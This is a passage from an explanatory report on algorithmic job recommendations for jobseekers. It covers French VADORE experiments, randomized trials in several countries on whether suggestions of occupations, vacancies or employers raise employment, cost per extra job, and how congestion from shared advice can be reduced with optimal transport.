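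Good recommendations might make people choosier, since someone who expects better suggestions next week has less reason to apply today. The formula assumes this doesn't happen. Bied and colleagues show that choosiness shrinks the benefit of a good list but can't turn it into a loss.

### Two experiments with real jobseekers

In March 2022 the team emailed 102,314 randomly chosen jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 opened the list and took part. Each saw ten recommendations from one of five methods, assigned at random. The methods were the rule-based score, VADORE and three mixes of the two. The mixes started from a pool of vacancies that did well on either ranking or fairly well on both. They kept the top quarter, half or three quarters of the pool by VADORE's score, then sorted those by the rule-based score.

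The half mix did best on clicks and ratings. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies from the rule-based list, and the half mix raised this by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%. People also gave the top two jobs a score out of ten, which averaged 4.2 for the rule-based list and 0.24 points more for the half mix. VADORE alone raised clicks by 0.46 points. The gap between VADORE and the half mix could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the rules did badly than that mixing beats VADORE. The rule-based list led to fewer than one application per 200 recommendations. None of the mixes raised applications by more than chance could explain, and the whole experiment led to three recorded hires.

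The team then built improved models, including one that predicted applications. VADORE.2 still aimed at hires, but it also used the rule-based criteria and a prediction of whether the person would apply. In June 2023 the service emailed 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part. As before, each participant was randomly assigned a method and received ten recommendations. The six methods were the rules, a retrained VADORE, VADORE.2, the application model, an equal mix of VADORE.2 and the rules, and XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees to predict hires.

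| Method | Applications per 1,000 recommendations | Recorded hires per 10,000 recommendations | Average value by the formula (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score | 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| VADORE | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| XGBoost | 5.3 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
| Half mix of VADORE.2 and rules | 5.3 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Application model | 6.9 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| VADORE.2 | 6.0 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| Best possible list by the formula | – | – | 1.35 |

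VADORE.2 and the application model roughly doubled applications compared with the rules, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. All four new methods also raised clicks by at least one percentage point. But even the jobs recommended by the application model, the best-rated method, scored only about 5.7 out of ten on average.

Neither experiment had a group without recommendations, so the results can show which list people responded to more, but not whether any list helped people find work. The researchers describe the experiments as tests of design. The next section covers trials that did have comparison groups.

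### How close the lists came to the best possible

To fill in the last column of the table, the researchers had to estimate *p* and *a* for each recommendation. They estimated *a* from all 309,730 recommendations in the second experiment and *p* from the 1,752 that led to an application. Both estimates used the vacancy's scores from the different methods as inputs. The researchers made the estimates on a random half of the data, scored the lists on the other half, and repeated this 500 times. They also applied the formula to all the open vacancies to find the top ten for each person.

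By this measure VADORE.2 reached about 90% of the best possible value, the application model 83% and the rule-based score 24%. The estimated hiring probability was 0.43% for jobs on the rule-based list and 1.87% for those on VADORE.2's. The simpler rule, *p* × *a*, gave almost identical numbers (1.21 against 1.22 for VADORE.2) because people applied for so few of the recommended jobs. Bied and colleagues conclude that the gap between behaviour and welfare is real but modest in their data. They expect it to be larger where recommendations change people's applications more.

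The comparison depends largely on one of the methods being compared, because VADORE.2's score was the only one that clearly predicted hires among people who applied. Recorded hires don't support VADORE.2's first place. The published rates imply only about 30 hires in the whole second experiment, including about one from the rule-based list. For VADORE.2's roughly 83,000 recommendations, its estimated probabilities imply about ten hires, but its recorded rate implies three or four. These numbers are too small to show that the model is wrong, but nobody yet knows whether the highest-value list gets more people hired than the half mix or XGBoost, which both had higher recorded rates.

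The application data support the basic idea better. Because people were randomly assigned their lists, the researchers could check how the rule-based score and the hiring probability each affected applications, and both mattered. A job with a 2% hiring probability needed a rule-based score roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to draw as many applications as a job with a 6% probability. People take their chances into account, much as the model assumes.

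### Do jobseekers know their chances?

The model also assumes that people know *p* for each vacancy when they decide whether to apply, and there is good evidence that they don't. Crépon and colleagues asked French jobseekers how likely an application in their target occupation was to lead to an offer. Respondents whom a prediction model classed as optimistic about finding work said 30.9% on average, and those it classed as pessimistic said 20.5%. Among the applications used to calibrate VADORE, 4.4% led to a hire. Offer and hire rates aren't strictly comparable, since people can turn an offer down, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

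The shop assistant's real chance of being hired is 4.4%, so she should apply only for jobs worth about €670 or more to her. If she mistakenly believes it is 25%, she will apply for any job worth more than €110. Many of those applications will cost her more than they bring, yet the formula will treat each one as evidence that she wanted the job and was right to apply.

If everyone overestimates every job by the same proportion, the formula probably still ranks jobs in about the right order, because it multiplies by the real hiring probability. Overestimation does more damage when people overrate particular jobs, such as the one with the fashion brand. There is a hint of this in the first French experiment, where some participants saw stars for fit and hiring chances. The stars lowered ratings of the rule-based list's jobs by 0.28 points out of ten, which suggests that participants learned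 something from them, but they had no clear effect on clicks or applications.

Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021) found in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* that jobseekers' beliefs help predict who finds work, but that people don't lower their expectations as unemployment continues, and the long-term unemployed are especially over-optimistic.

Telling all jobseekers their true chances may not be the answer either. In *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), Crépon, Frot and Gaillac followed a panel of French jobseekers and found that, on average, they overestimated their chance of finding work in the short term by 24 percentage points. Around 30% were strongly over-optimistic, but 16% to 20% were pessimistic. In a simulation, learning how often job offers really come made pessimists search 34% harder and raised their chance of finding a job within three months by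 1.3 percentage points. The effect on optimists could go either way, because they would accept lower pay but might also lose heart. Unlike a star rating, which looks the same to everyone, an adviser can judge how to give bad news to a particular client.

### Ignoring the competition

The model ranks vacancies for each person separately and ignores the lists that other people receive. VADORE accounts for the applications a vacancy has already received, but not for the extra ones its own recommendations will bring. If the service recommends the hotel job to hundreds of people and the shop assistant's chance of being hired there falls from 6% to 2%, the job's value drops from 0.0098 to about 0.0033, below that of the warehouse job.

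Jobseekers don't fully allow for this themselves. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports several large experiments on an online job platform. Showing people which vacancies had few or no applicants raised applications to those vacancies by 0.9% to 6.4%, which implies that some people had not already known.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) found that online advice in Denmark raised hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% in regions where fewer than half of jobseekers received it. Their later summary, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, attributes the effects to changes in how people compete for vacancies, and warns against assuming that advice will work as well at scale. The French service has already used recommendations that account for this competition, according to *Personalized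 Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026). A later section covers congestion in full.

### Pay, stability, a new career or a quick placement

Bied and colleagues assume that the service wants what is best for jobseekers, and they set aside employers' interests and wider social goals. Many services have other aims as well, and a different aim can reverse the ranking. Suppose the hotel job is a three-month contract, the fashion job usually lasts a year, and the warehouse job usually lasts two. A service that wants as many placements as possible this quarter would recommend the hotel job, which has the highest chance of leading to a hire. A service that wants people to stay in work would multiply each job's chance of leading to a hire by its expected length in months. This gives 0.12 for the warehouse, 0.072 for the fashion brand and 0.027 for the hotel, so the service would recommend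 the warehouse. The shop assistant would probably not apply for the warehouse job, so the service would be overriding her tastes for the sake of stability.

Aiming for higher pay can also conflict with finding work quickly. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which telling jobseekers what comparable people earned led them to ask for more pay, and they took longer to find work. A service that measures itself by time to re-employment would count that as a failure, though the jobseekers might disagree if they eventually got better jobs.

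Career changers fare worst under any of these scores. Someone who wants to leave retail has little relevant experience elsewhere, so their probability of being hired in a new field is low, and when a model is trained on past hires, most of the retail workers in its data will have moved to other retail jobs. The formula also scores each application separately, so it doesn't account for a course that would raise the person's hiring probability from 2% to 20% next year. Advising people on such steps is a central part of a career adviser's work, and none of the methods in the French experiments includes it.

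Whoever designs a list of recommended jobs usually chooses an aim for it, often without calling it one. Whoever set the French service's weights, for example, decided that a permanent contract would hardly affect which jobs people see. When Bied and colleagues let jobseekers' own applications set the weights, distance mattered about as much as occupation, although the service gives it less than a third of the weight, and skills mattered much less. Their data covered one week in transport and logistics and included only 869 people who had applied for a job, which is too little to justify copying these weights. The results do show that the service's experts and its users can disagree about what makes a job suitable.

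In some countries, legislators influence what the list should aim for. Germany's parliament passed a reform of basic income support in March 2026, with a separate section that gives priority to placing claimants in work. The labour ministry states that lasting employment remains a goal and that the reform should still avoid "revolving door" effects, where people are soon back on benefit (BMAS, 2026). The country's employment agency has since updated its four-phase counselling model to match (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). A recommender that maximised quick hires would fit the new priority but could undermine the goal of lasting work. The law leaves the agency to decide how to balance the two, and a scoring formula would have to express that balance as a number.

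Britain is moving in the other direction, at least in its stated policy. Its jobcentres long expected claimants to take any job, then a better job, then a career. Citizens Advice's *Empowerment or Enforcement?* reports criticism that this approach is unrealistic because people find it hard to progress from low-quality work. In *Jobcentres*, the minister McGovern (2025) promised a new service that would also help people who want to earn more, change career or retrain, and the government's page for the *Jobs and careers service* offers "smart job matching" as part of it. A UK Parliament committee thought the service could put much more emphasis on people's aspirations, but feared it might be little more than a rebranding. One practical test will be what the matching software aims for, because if it ranks jobs by the chance of a quick hire, claimants will still get "any job" first.

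A tool could also let jobseekers choose whether to prioritise a quick job, better pay, more security or a new field, and rank the list accordingly. The calculations would be no harder, but each aim needs its own outcome data, such as how long past hires stayed in their jobs. Where unemployment benefits depend on active job search, the employment service might limit the choice. It would also have to pick a default, which would probably decide what most jobseekers see, since few people change defaults.

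## Do job recommendations help people find work?

Recommendations help some people find work, but the average gain is small. The evidence comes from trials that compared people who got recommendations of occupations, vacancies or employers with similar people who got none.

### Suggesting other occupations

In *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller had about 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. Everyone searched in their own way for the first four weeks, then half of them switched to a redesigned site. It started from the occupation a person wanted, added vacancies in other occupations that people with similar skills had moved into, and showed local demand for each occupation. The group using it got 44% more interviews, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Digital career advisor boosts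 prospects for jobless*. Members of that group who had been searching narrowly got twice as many interviews as similar people on the ordinary site.

The extra interviews may not have led to more jobs, since an employer might interview a former shop assistant for a hotel job and then hire someone who has worked in a hotel. The trial was too small to show whether they did, and the researchers had no official employment records.

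Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022) tried again with people who were much harder to place. In *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, they built suggestions into the job search site of Ingeus, a private company that supports jobseekers for the British government. The trial began in Greater Manchester in January 2019. Participants had been out of work for more than five years on average. Over half had a disability, and about one in ten had never had a job. When people in the treatment group chose an occupation to search for, the site added up to ten more to the search, which they could remove. It also listed 18 occupations that were in high demand and needed no qualifications.

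The main results cover only the 800 people, out of 1,394 who registered, who searched on the site at least once. Within ten months, 16% of the comparison group had found a stable job, meaning one that lasted at least six months. The share was about five percentage points higher in the treatment group. After nine months, 8% of the comparison group had earned a total of at least £3,415, which is six months' pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. This share was about three percentage points higher in the treatment group.

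Both differences are statistically significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, but neither is once the people who never searched are included. Participants' behaviour provides some supporting evidence. The treatment group's searches covered nearly four times as many occupations, and those who found stable work were more likely to find it in one of the 18 listed occupations. The journal version, *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026), describes the effects as large.

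The Dutch trial was much bigger and offered much simpler help. For *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025) worked with the national public employment service, which emailed people looking for work in 21 occupations with few vacancies, such as taxi driver, graphic designer and animal caretaker. These occupations averaged about 0.04 vacancies per jobseeker. The service told people that their prospects were poor and listed seven to nine other occupations, chosen because many people had moved to them from the jobseeker's occupation and because they averaged more than 0.5 vacancies per jobseeker. A coloured bar showed the chance of finding a job in each. About 20,000 people got the email in April 2021 and most got a reminder in May, while another 10,000 got no email.

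Eighteen months later, 55.9% of the comparison group were in work. Among people who had got the emails, the share was 2.9 percentage points (5.2%) higher. Their average monthly hours were 6.0% higher and their earnings 6.4% higher.

Those figures come from about a third of the people in the trial. The main analysis left out everyone who already had some paid work, because the treatment and comparison groups had differed in hours worked even before the first email. It also left out seven occupations that were short of vacancies mainly because of the pandemic. The researchers found no clear effect on people without work in those seven occupations, or on people with some work in the other occupations. Across all 20,632 people who had no work at the start, the average gain in employment was about 1.4 points. That is probably a better guide to what a service would achieve by emailing everyone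 whose occupation currently looks bad.

The emails probably worked because they told people something new. In a survey before the trial, jobseekers estimated that an application had about a 10% chance of leading to an offer, whether the occupation had many vacancies or few. Most (78%) weren't searching in any of the occupations the service later suggested.

The newest of these trials asked whether a skills test gives better suggestions than a work history. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, recruited just over 1,250 jobseekers in the Swiss canton of Zurich between September 2022 and June 2023. Everyone took an online assessment of twelve skills and traits, including memory, time management and tolerance of stress. The research team's site then gave one group recommendations that reflected their last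 job, gave another group recommendations that also drew on their test scores, and gave a third group none. It ranked occupations by a distance, with the closest first:

distance = (distance on the twelve tested skills + average distance in nine other areas) / 2

The nine other areas include interests, knowledge and education. The experience-based list compares the new occupation with the person's last job in both terms. The skill-profile list uses the person's own test scores instead of the last job in the first term, which covers the twelve skills, and keeps the second term the same. Suppose bookkeeping is 0.8 away from shop work on the twelve skills but only 0.2 away from the shop assistant's own scores, and 0.6 away from shop work in the other areas. Averaging the two terms gives an experience-based distance of 0.7 and a skill-profile distance of 0.4, so bookkeeping moves up her list.

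Over eight months, both kinds of recommendation raised the share of people who found jobs, but neither increase was statistically significant. Each group had only about 420 people, so if half the comparison group found work, a gain of less than about seven percentage points would not have been significant. The skill-profile list clearly helped people who had little experience in their last job and whose skills suited it badly. The two lists share half their formula, which limited how much difference the skills test could make in the trial.

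### Recommending vacancies and employers

Sweden tested the click-based recommender on Platsbanken from April 2021 to March 2022, in a trial covering about 1.9 million users, 605,000 vacancies and 59 million recommendations. Le Barbanchon and colleagues showed recommendations to a random half of the users. They also picked a random half of the vacancies and never recommended them to anyone, so they could check whether people were more likely to end up in a job the site had recommended to them than in one that ranked just as high but was not recommended.

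*How can traditional AI improve search and matching*, the newest version of the study by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, reports that employment was 0.6% higher in the six months after people first saw recommendations, or about six more people in work for every 1,000 who would have been employed anyway. Recommending a vacancy to someone raised their chance of working at that workplace by 5%. The 2023 draft gave these figures as 0.7% and 10%, and the older numbers still circulate.

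The researchers found only limited congestion, or crowding of applicants onto the same vacancies. From November 2021 they withheld recommendations in a random half of local labour markets outside Stockholm. In the 2023 draft, vacancies the site never recommended drew about as many clicks in markets with recommendations as in markets without them. Recommended vacancies got 2% more applications, but the firms that posted them did not measurably hire more people.

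*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports a French trial of employer recommendations from La Bonne Boîte, the website launched in 2015 that predicts which firms will hire. The trial took place around 2020 and included about 800,000 registered jobseekers. About 500,000 of them got emails with links to a few named firms, drawn from a pool of 40,000 establishments. Some of the firms were likely to hire in the person's own occupation, and others in a related one.

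The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. All of the gain came from firms on the site, and hiring by other firms did not change. A jobseeker was also 18% more likely to get a job at a firm if the email had named it. This is good evidence that the recommendations themselves made the difference, because a mere reminder to look for work should not have favoured the named firms so much.

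About one in 143 of the applications that the recommendations prompted led to a job. These applications were mostly speculative, sent to firms that might not have advertised a vacancy, but they were 2.7 times as likely to lead to a job as applications to the average firm on the site would have been.

### Why small trials report big effects

The gains tend to be smaller in the larger trials.

| Trial | People | Outcome | Rise over the comparison group |
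|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 300 | Job interviews | 44% |
| Greater Manchester | 800 | Stable job within ten months | about 31% |
| Zurich | over 1,250 | Job within eight months | positive, but could be chance |
| Netherlands | 10,738 | In work after 18 months | 5.2% |
| Sweden | about 245,000 | Employment within six months | 0.6% |
| France | about 800,000 | Finding a short-term job | 1% |

(The Swedish figure counts only the users whose employment records the researchers could see.)

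Chance probably explains part of the five-point gain in Manchester, which is more likely to be too high than too low. With 298 people in the comparison group and 502 in the treatment group, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.8 points, so a gain has to reach about 4.6 points to be statistically significant even at the 10% level. If the suggestions added two points, most trials of that size would find no significant effect, and the few that did would report more than double the true gain. The researchers calculated that 500 to 1,500 people would be enough only if the gain were very large.

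Some of the difference is probably real, however. The Manchester and Dutch trials chose people whose search was going badly, whereas Platsbanken recommended jobs to anyone who visited regularly, and many of its users already had work.

Large trials can also miss small effects. In early results from the Swedish project, Rathelot (2021) reported no average effect on job finding or earnings, although people clicked more on the recommended vacancies. A service relying only on those results would have concluded that the recommender didn't work.

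Researchers who test many outcomes will find a few statistically significant results by luck. They can guard against this by publicly registering their main outcomes and methods before they see the results. The Manchester team did so for both the stable job and the earnings threshold. The Dutch team registered its main outcomes and its plan to look separately at people who had been unemployed for longer and at the pandemic occupations.

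The Zurich result for badly matched people should be treated with more caution. The trial compared two kinds of recommendation across four groups, defined by how well people's last job fitted and how much experience they had, which makes eight comparisons. If neither kind had any effect, the chance that at least one of the eight would look significant at the 5% level is about a third (1 − 0.95⁸). The finding makes sense, since these people have little experience to lose by switching, but another trial should confirm it before a service relies on it.

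### Why most effects are small

A recommendation helps someone find work only if they apply for a job they would not otherwise have applied for and are hired. In the French trial, people applied to about 7% of the recommended firms, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to about 6% without the email. A hundred recommendations therefore produced about one extra application. One in 143 of those extra applications led to a hire, so it took about 14,300 recommendations to produce one extra hire.

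Jobseekers who ignored the emails may have been sensible. At the last section's made-up costs of €20 for an application and €10 for a rejection, applying with a 1 in 143 chance of success is worthwhile only if the job would leave the applicant about €4,300 better off. Sending ten such applications would give a jobseeker roughly a 7% chance of getting at least one job, if the success rate stayed the same.

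Many people would have found the vacancies recommended to them anyway, partly because a good recommender, like the Swedish one, predicts what people already want. Users who saw its recommendations clicked on those vacancies 44% more often but on everything else 1% less, and their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. These figures imply that recommended vacancies made up about 3% of clicks, so even a large increase in clicks on them hardly changed the overall search.

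The extra applications also succeed less often than the ones people send unprompted. In the 2023 draft, Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimated that people sent 9% more applications to the vacancies recommended to them. This would have raised their chance of working in those jobs by 3.1% if the extra applications had succeeded at the usual rate, but the lower success rate reduced that gain by about one percentage point.

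Suggesting a new occupation has a similar problem. In the French trial, applications in a person's own occupation succeeded 1.5 times as often as applications in a neighbouring one. Changing occupation therefore helps only if the prospects in the new one are good enough to make up for the lower success rate. In the Dutch trial, the suggested occupations had more than twelve times as many vacancies per jobseeker, which was probably more than enough to compensate. A recommender that broadens people's search without checking demand could easily lower their chances of finding work.

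General tips seem to do even less than recommendations. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues found only modest changes in how people searched for work after the French public employment service encouraged them to use an online coaching platform (*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*).

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that advised Swiss officials on which canton to send refugees to. For half of about 2,000 cases, the software recommended the canton where its model predicted the best overall employment, within quotas. For the other half, it picked a canton at random within identical quotas. Officials had the final say and didn't know which kind of recommendation they were seeing. They usually accepted it, so cases in the first half were 88 percentage points more likely to go to the algorithm's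 chosen canton than cases in the second half.

Over three years, adults in the comparison group worked for 22.3% of the months, and the algorithm added 2.2 percentage points, a rise of about 10%. Plausible values for the gain range from almost nothing to 4.3 points. No gain was visible in the first year, but by the end of the third year the share of cases with someone in work was 5.2 points higher than the comparison group's 47.7%. A six-month follow-up, as in Sweden, would have missed this gain.

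Choosing where a refugee will live is a much bigger decision than emailing someone a list of firms, and the algorithm had no data on people's education, occupations or language skills. Even so, the comparison suggests that services should worry at least as much about whether people act on recommendations as about how good the recommendations are.

None of these trials used a large language model to produce recommendations. A model that reads CVs and adverts well could raise the success rate of the extra applications that recommendations prompt. On the French figures, though, doubling that rate without increasing the number of applications would only turn the 1% rise into about 2%. Doubling the number of equally good extra applications would have the same effect, so a tool that also helped people apply might increase both the number and the success rate.

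### Who gains most

In several trials, job recommendations helped people who had been out of work for a long time more than others. In Manchester, they made those unemployed for more than 18 months about seven percentage points more likely to have found a stable job after nine months, but had no measurable effect on the rest. In the Dutch trial, the gain was quick and clear for people unemployed for at least 24 weeks, but small and uncertain at first for the others. The Edinburgh study found a similar pattern with a threshold of only three months, though few of its participants had been out of work for long.

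The most likely reason is that people who have searched in their usual way for months without success are readier to try something else. The long-term unemployed in the Dutch survey were more pessimistic about finding a job. They were also older and slightly less educated than the others, which might have made them less willing to change occupation, so time out of work does seem to matter in itself. In Manchester, another possible explanation is that people who had recently joined the programme were dealing with many other changes and may have ignored the suggestions.

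In Sweden, the gains were larger for unemployed people and people with less education. They were also larger for vacancies with several openings and for older postings, which are easy to miss because they appear further down the search results. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also found signs that recommendations helped more when they went beyond a person's usual occupations.

In Edinburgh, job recommendations most helped people who had been considering few occupations, whereas in Sweden they most helped people who had already been looking over a wide geographic area. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone who has considered only one occupation has more to learn from the suggestions, and someone who is willing to travel can act on more of them.

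The obvious candidate for a list of alternative occupations is a client who has spent six months looking for work in an occupation with hardly any vacancies. A client who already works part-time is a much less promising candidate. In the trials, people were free to ignore the suggestions. Belot and colleagues' report on the Dutch trial cites other research in which jobseekers who were required to search more broadly became less likely to find work, so an adviser who makes following the list a condition of receiving benefits shouldn't expect the same results.

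### The quality of the jobs

The Dutch emails do not appear to have raised employment by pushing people into worse jobs, as some critics of quick placement fear. Among people who had work, those who had received the emails worked about as many hours and earned about as much as the comparison group. In a survey of people who had found jobs, 15% of recipients were in the occupation they had originally wanted, against 21% of the comparison group, so more of them had changed direction, without an obvious loss of pay. The survey covered only a small minority of participants, but the gap is too large for differences in who replied to explain it.

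In Sweden, Le Barbanchon and colleagues found little effect on how well people and jobs matched on average, as the economist Andreas Kostøl noted in a 2023 discussion of their paper. In Manchester, the main outcome was a measure of job quality, because it counted only jobs that lasted six months. The French result is the least encouraging, since the gain was in short-term contracts. A temporary job may lead to a permanent one, but the person may equally need an adviser again in three months.

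None of these measures shows whether people liked their new jobs, which matters most for someone who has given up the occupation they trained for.

### Cost per person and cost per job

Small gains can be worthwhile if they cost very little. Belot and colleagues estimate that giving the Manchester suggestions to one more jobseeker costs essentially nothing, although designing them and building them into the site took several months. They compare this with a programme in Geneva that gave long-term unemployed people individual help with applications and contacted employers for them. The Geneva programme raised employment by a similar amount, about five percentage points, in the first year, but the effect disappeared in the second. The programme cost 1,000 Swiss francs per person a month for the first six months and 500 a month for the next six.

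The Geneva programme cost 9,000 francs for each person who stayed a year. A five-point gain means one extra person in work for every twenty helped, so each extra person in work cost 180,000 francs. The true figure is probably lower, because people who found work early presumably stopped using the service. If a recommender cost €2 per user a year to run and got three more people in every thousand into work, a gain of the size seen in Sweden, each extra person in work would cost about €670.

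That comparison shows why services like these tools, but it doesn't show that a recommender can replace an adviser. The Geneva programme worked with people one at a time, while a recommender may do nothing for a client who can't write a CV. A service that cut its advisers to pay for a recommender would lose whatever those advisers were achieving, and none of the trials tested replacing advisers this way.

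Cheap advice doesn't always save the employment service money. Over 18 months, the Dutch emails raised total earnings by an average of about €876 per person in the main analysis but didn't measurably reduce unemployment benefit payments, so most of the financial gain went to the jobseekers. Dutch claimants can keep part of their benefit while they work, and many of those who gained most were probably close to using up their entitlement.

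Belot and colleagues used a model of the Dutch labour market to estimate that for every three extra jobs people in the trial found, other people found about one fewer. The next section covers this displacement, including the Danish trial that tested it directly.

A planned evaluation with France Travail, the French public employment service, may produce better figures on cost. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes the study, which was funded in 2025 and will measure a recommender's cost-effectiveness for the service and for firms. It will also check whether the recommender serves some groups of jobseekers worse than others.

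## What happens when many jobseekers get the same advice?

Advice that helps one jobseeker may help much less when a service gives it to thousands. This problem, called congestion, arises because only one person can fill each job.

Suppose a service has 1,000 jobseekers and 200 equally good vacancies with one opening each, and its recommender shows everybody the same ten. People apply for 5% of the vacancies they see, which makes 500 applications. Ten vacancies get 50 applicants each and the other 190 get none, so at most ten people find work and an application has a 2% chance of success.

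If the service spreads the same 10,000 recommendations evenly, each vacancy appears on 50 lists and gets 2.5 applicants on average. About 8% of vacancies (0.95⁵⁰) still get none by chance, so up to about 185 can hire someone, and an application's chance of success rises to as much as 37%.

The example exaggerates the benefit because it assumes employers would hire any applicant. If only one applicant in 20 were good enough, the ten crowded vacancies would produce about nine hires, while the evenly spread lists would produce about 24.

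AI tools that write applications could make crowding worse or better. If they led people to apply for 20% of the vacancies they see, employers would receive 2,000 applications. If everyone saw the same ten vacancies, there would still be at most ten hires, and each application's chance of success would drop to at most 0.5%. If vacancies were spread evenly across people's lists and employers were choosy, hires would rise from about 24 to about 79, provided the extra applications were as good as the old ones.

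### How much real recommenders crowd people together

For each jobseeker in transport and logistics, Alfonso Naya and colleagues looked at the vacancy ranked first by VADORE, the French model that predicts hires. There were more than three jobseekers for every vacancy, yet the top-ranked vacancies made up less than 10% of the vacancies. Half of the jobseekers had the same top-ranked vacancy as at least 229 others. A model that predicts hires probably tends to recommend the same vacancies to many people, because a vacancy that is easy for one driver to get is easy for most drivers.

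The researchers then recalculated each person's chances, assuming that everyone applied for their first choice and that the employer considered the strongest candidates first:

adjusted chance = own hiring probability × probability that no stronger candidate gets the job

A driver with a 5.6% hiring probability might have 90 stronger rivals, each with a 6% chance. The probability that none of the rivals gets the job is 0.94⁹⁰, or about 0.4%, so the driver's chance falls to about 0.02%. Half of the jobseekers had at least 90 stronger rivals, and half had an adjusted chance below 0.1%.

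Those figures are a worst case. In the later email experiments by Bied and colleagues, people applied for fewer than seven in every 1,000 recommended vacancies. At that rate, 229 rivals would send only one or two applications, though congestion would matter more if a tool got people to apply more often. Low application rates may be why the Swedish trial found little congestion. The French emails about employers also spread people over 40,000 establishments.

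### The Danish trial

The best evidence on real jobseekers comes from Denmark, where Altmann and colleagues ran a trial with all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment insurance benefit on 17 March 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week, and the trial added a dashboard to their personal page. One group saw how many vacancies were within 50 km in the occupations they were looking for. A second saw up to three alternative occupations that unemployed people from their occupation had often moved into. A third group saw both, and a comparison group saw only general information about the website.

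The researchers also varied the share of recipients who got advice in each of the 98 municipalities. The share was zero in ten municipalities, about 60% in 44, and about 90% in the other 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, the researchers measured the share with advice in each municipality and its neighbours together, which ranged from 10% to 91%.

The table shows how much more people with advice earned over the next 12 months than the comparison group in similar areas.

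| Local share of recipients with advice | Alternative occupations | Number of vacancies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | +8.7% | +8.5% | +7.8% |
| 50% to 75% | +0.8% | +2.1% | 0.0% |
| Over 75% | −1.4% | −0.5% | −0.6% |

Working hours followed the same pattern. Either kind of advice alone raised them by about 9.5% in areas where a low share of recipients got advice, but advice had no benefit where more than three quarters did. These differences don't appear in a simple nationwide comparison, which showed no clear effect of the suggested occupations on a year's earnings and a gain of 1.9% from the vacancy numbers.

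Altmann and colleagues explain the pattern by competition among the people who got advice. Similar jobseekers got similar suggestions, so many of them turned to the same occupations. Danish benefit recipients have to register their applications online, which let the team count applications per vacancy in each occupation. Where few people got advice, those who did applied in occupations with less competition than the comparison group faced, but this advantage disappeared where most people got it. The comparison group did no worse as the share rose, and may have gained slightly because others had switched to different occupations. Several earlier studies of job-search help, by contrast, found that it hurt the people who didn't receive it.

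This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. The data showed which occupations people applied for, but not which vacancies. The estimates are also imprecise, and they suggest that the advantage disappeared mostly because competition eased for the comparison group and rose only a little for people who received advice.

The size of the gain in low-share areas is uncertain too. In every municipality where anyone got advice, about 60% or more did, so a local share below half was possible only next to a municipality where nobody did. The 8.7% estimate therefore comes from a limited set of places, and plausible values run from about 3% to 14%. It is also surprisingly large, since the suggestions raised the share of applications sent to the suggested occupations only from 26.5% to about 27.1%. In their short summary for IZA World of Labor,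 the researchers put the gain at "more than 5%". The evidence that the gain shrinks as the local share of advised jobseekers rises is more convincing, because jobseekers in the same areas a year earlier showed no such pattern.

One response is to advise fewer people and choose those likely to benefit most. In areas where a small share of jobseekers got advice, suggesting other occupations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose chosen occupations had few vacancies as for the rest. Showing people vacancy numbers seemed to help more where vacancies were plentiful, though that difference could be due to chance.

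### Spreading the recommendations

To advise everyone, a service can spread its recommendations across vacancies. It could cap the number of people who see each vacancy, as the Swedish job board roughly did when it left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks. Some people then won't see a popular vacancy, so a fair system puts people in random order and lets them take turns, with one vacancy each per round.

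Optimal transport, a mathematical method, works out all the jobseekers' lists together. It pairs jobseekers with vacancies to get the best matching scores overall, while making sure each vacancy receives its share of people.

Suppose the shop assistant has a 60% chance at a hotel and 50% at a call centre, while a waiter has 70% at the hotel and 20% at the call centre. Ranking the jobs separately for each person sends both to the hotel. If the hotel considers the waiter first, the shop assistant's chance there falls to 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and the expected number of hires is 0.88. Optimal transport sends the waiter to the hotel and the shop assistant to the call centre, for 1.2 expected hires.

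*Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on logistics jobs around Paris, with 110,000 jobseekers, 14,200 vacancies and 450 known hires. It used a faster approximation that gets closer to the exact solution as a setting, ε, gets smaller.

| Method | Vacancies on at least one top-ten list | People whose actual job was in their top 10 | In their top 100 |
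|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking for each person | 25% | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Optimal transport, ε = 1 | 32% | 22.0% | 57.9% |
| Optimal transport, ε = 0.1 | 41% | 15.3% | 56.0% |
| Optimal transport, ε = 0.01 | 58% | 20.5% | 43.2% |
| Random list | 100% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Even the mildest version cut by almost a third the share of people whose top ten included their actual job. Part of that loss comes from the measure, which counts a list as a failure if it omits the person's actual job, even if it includes an equally good one with fewer rivals. When Alfonso Naya and colleagues adjusted people's chances for rivals, optimal transport improved them across the whole range, although the unadjusted chances looked worse.

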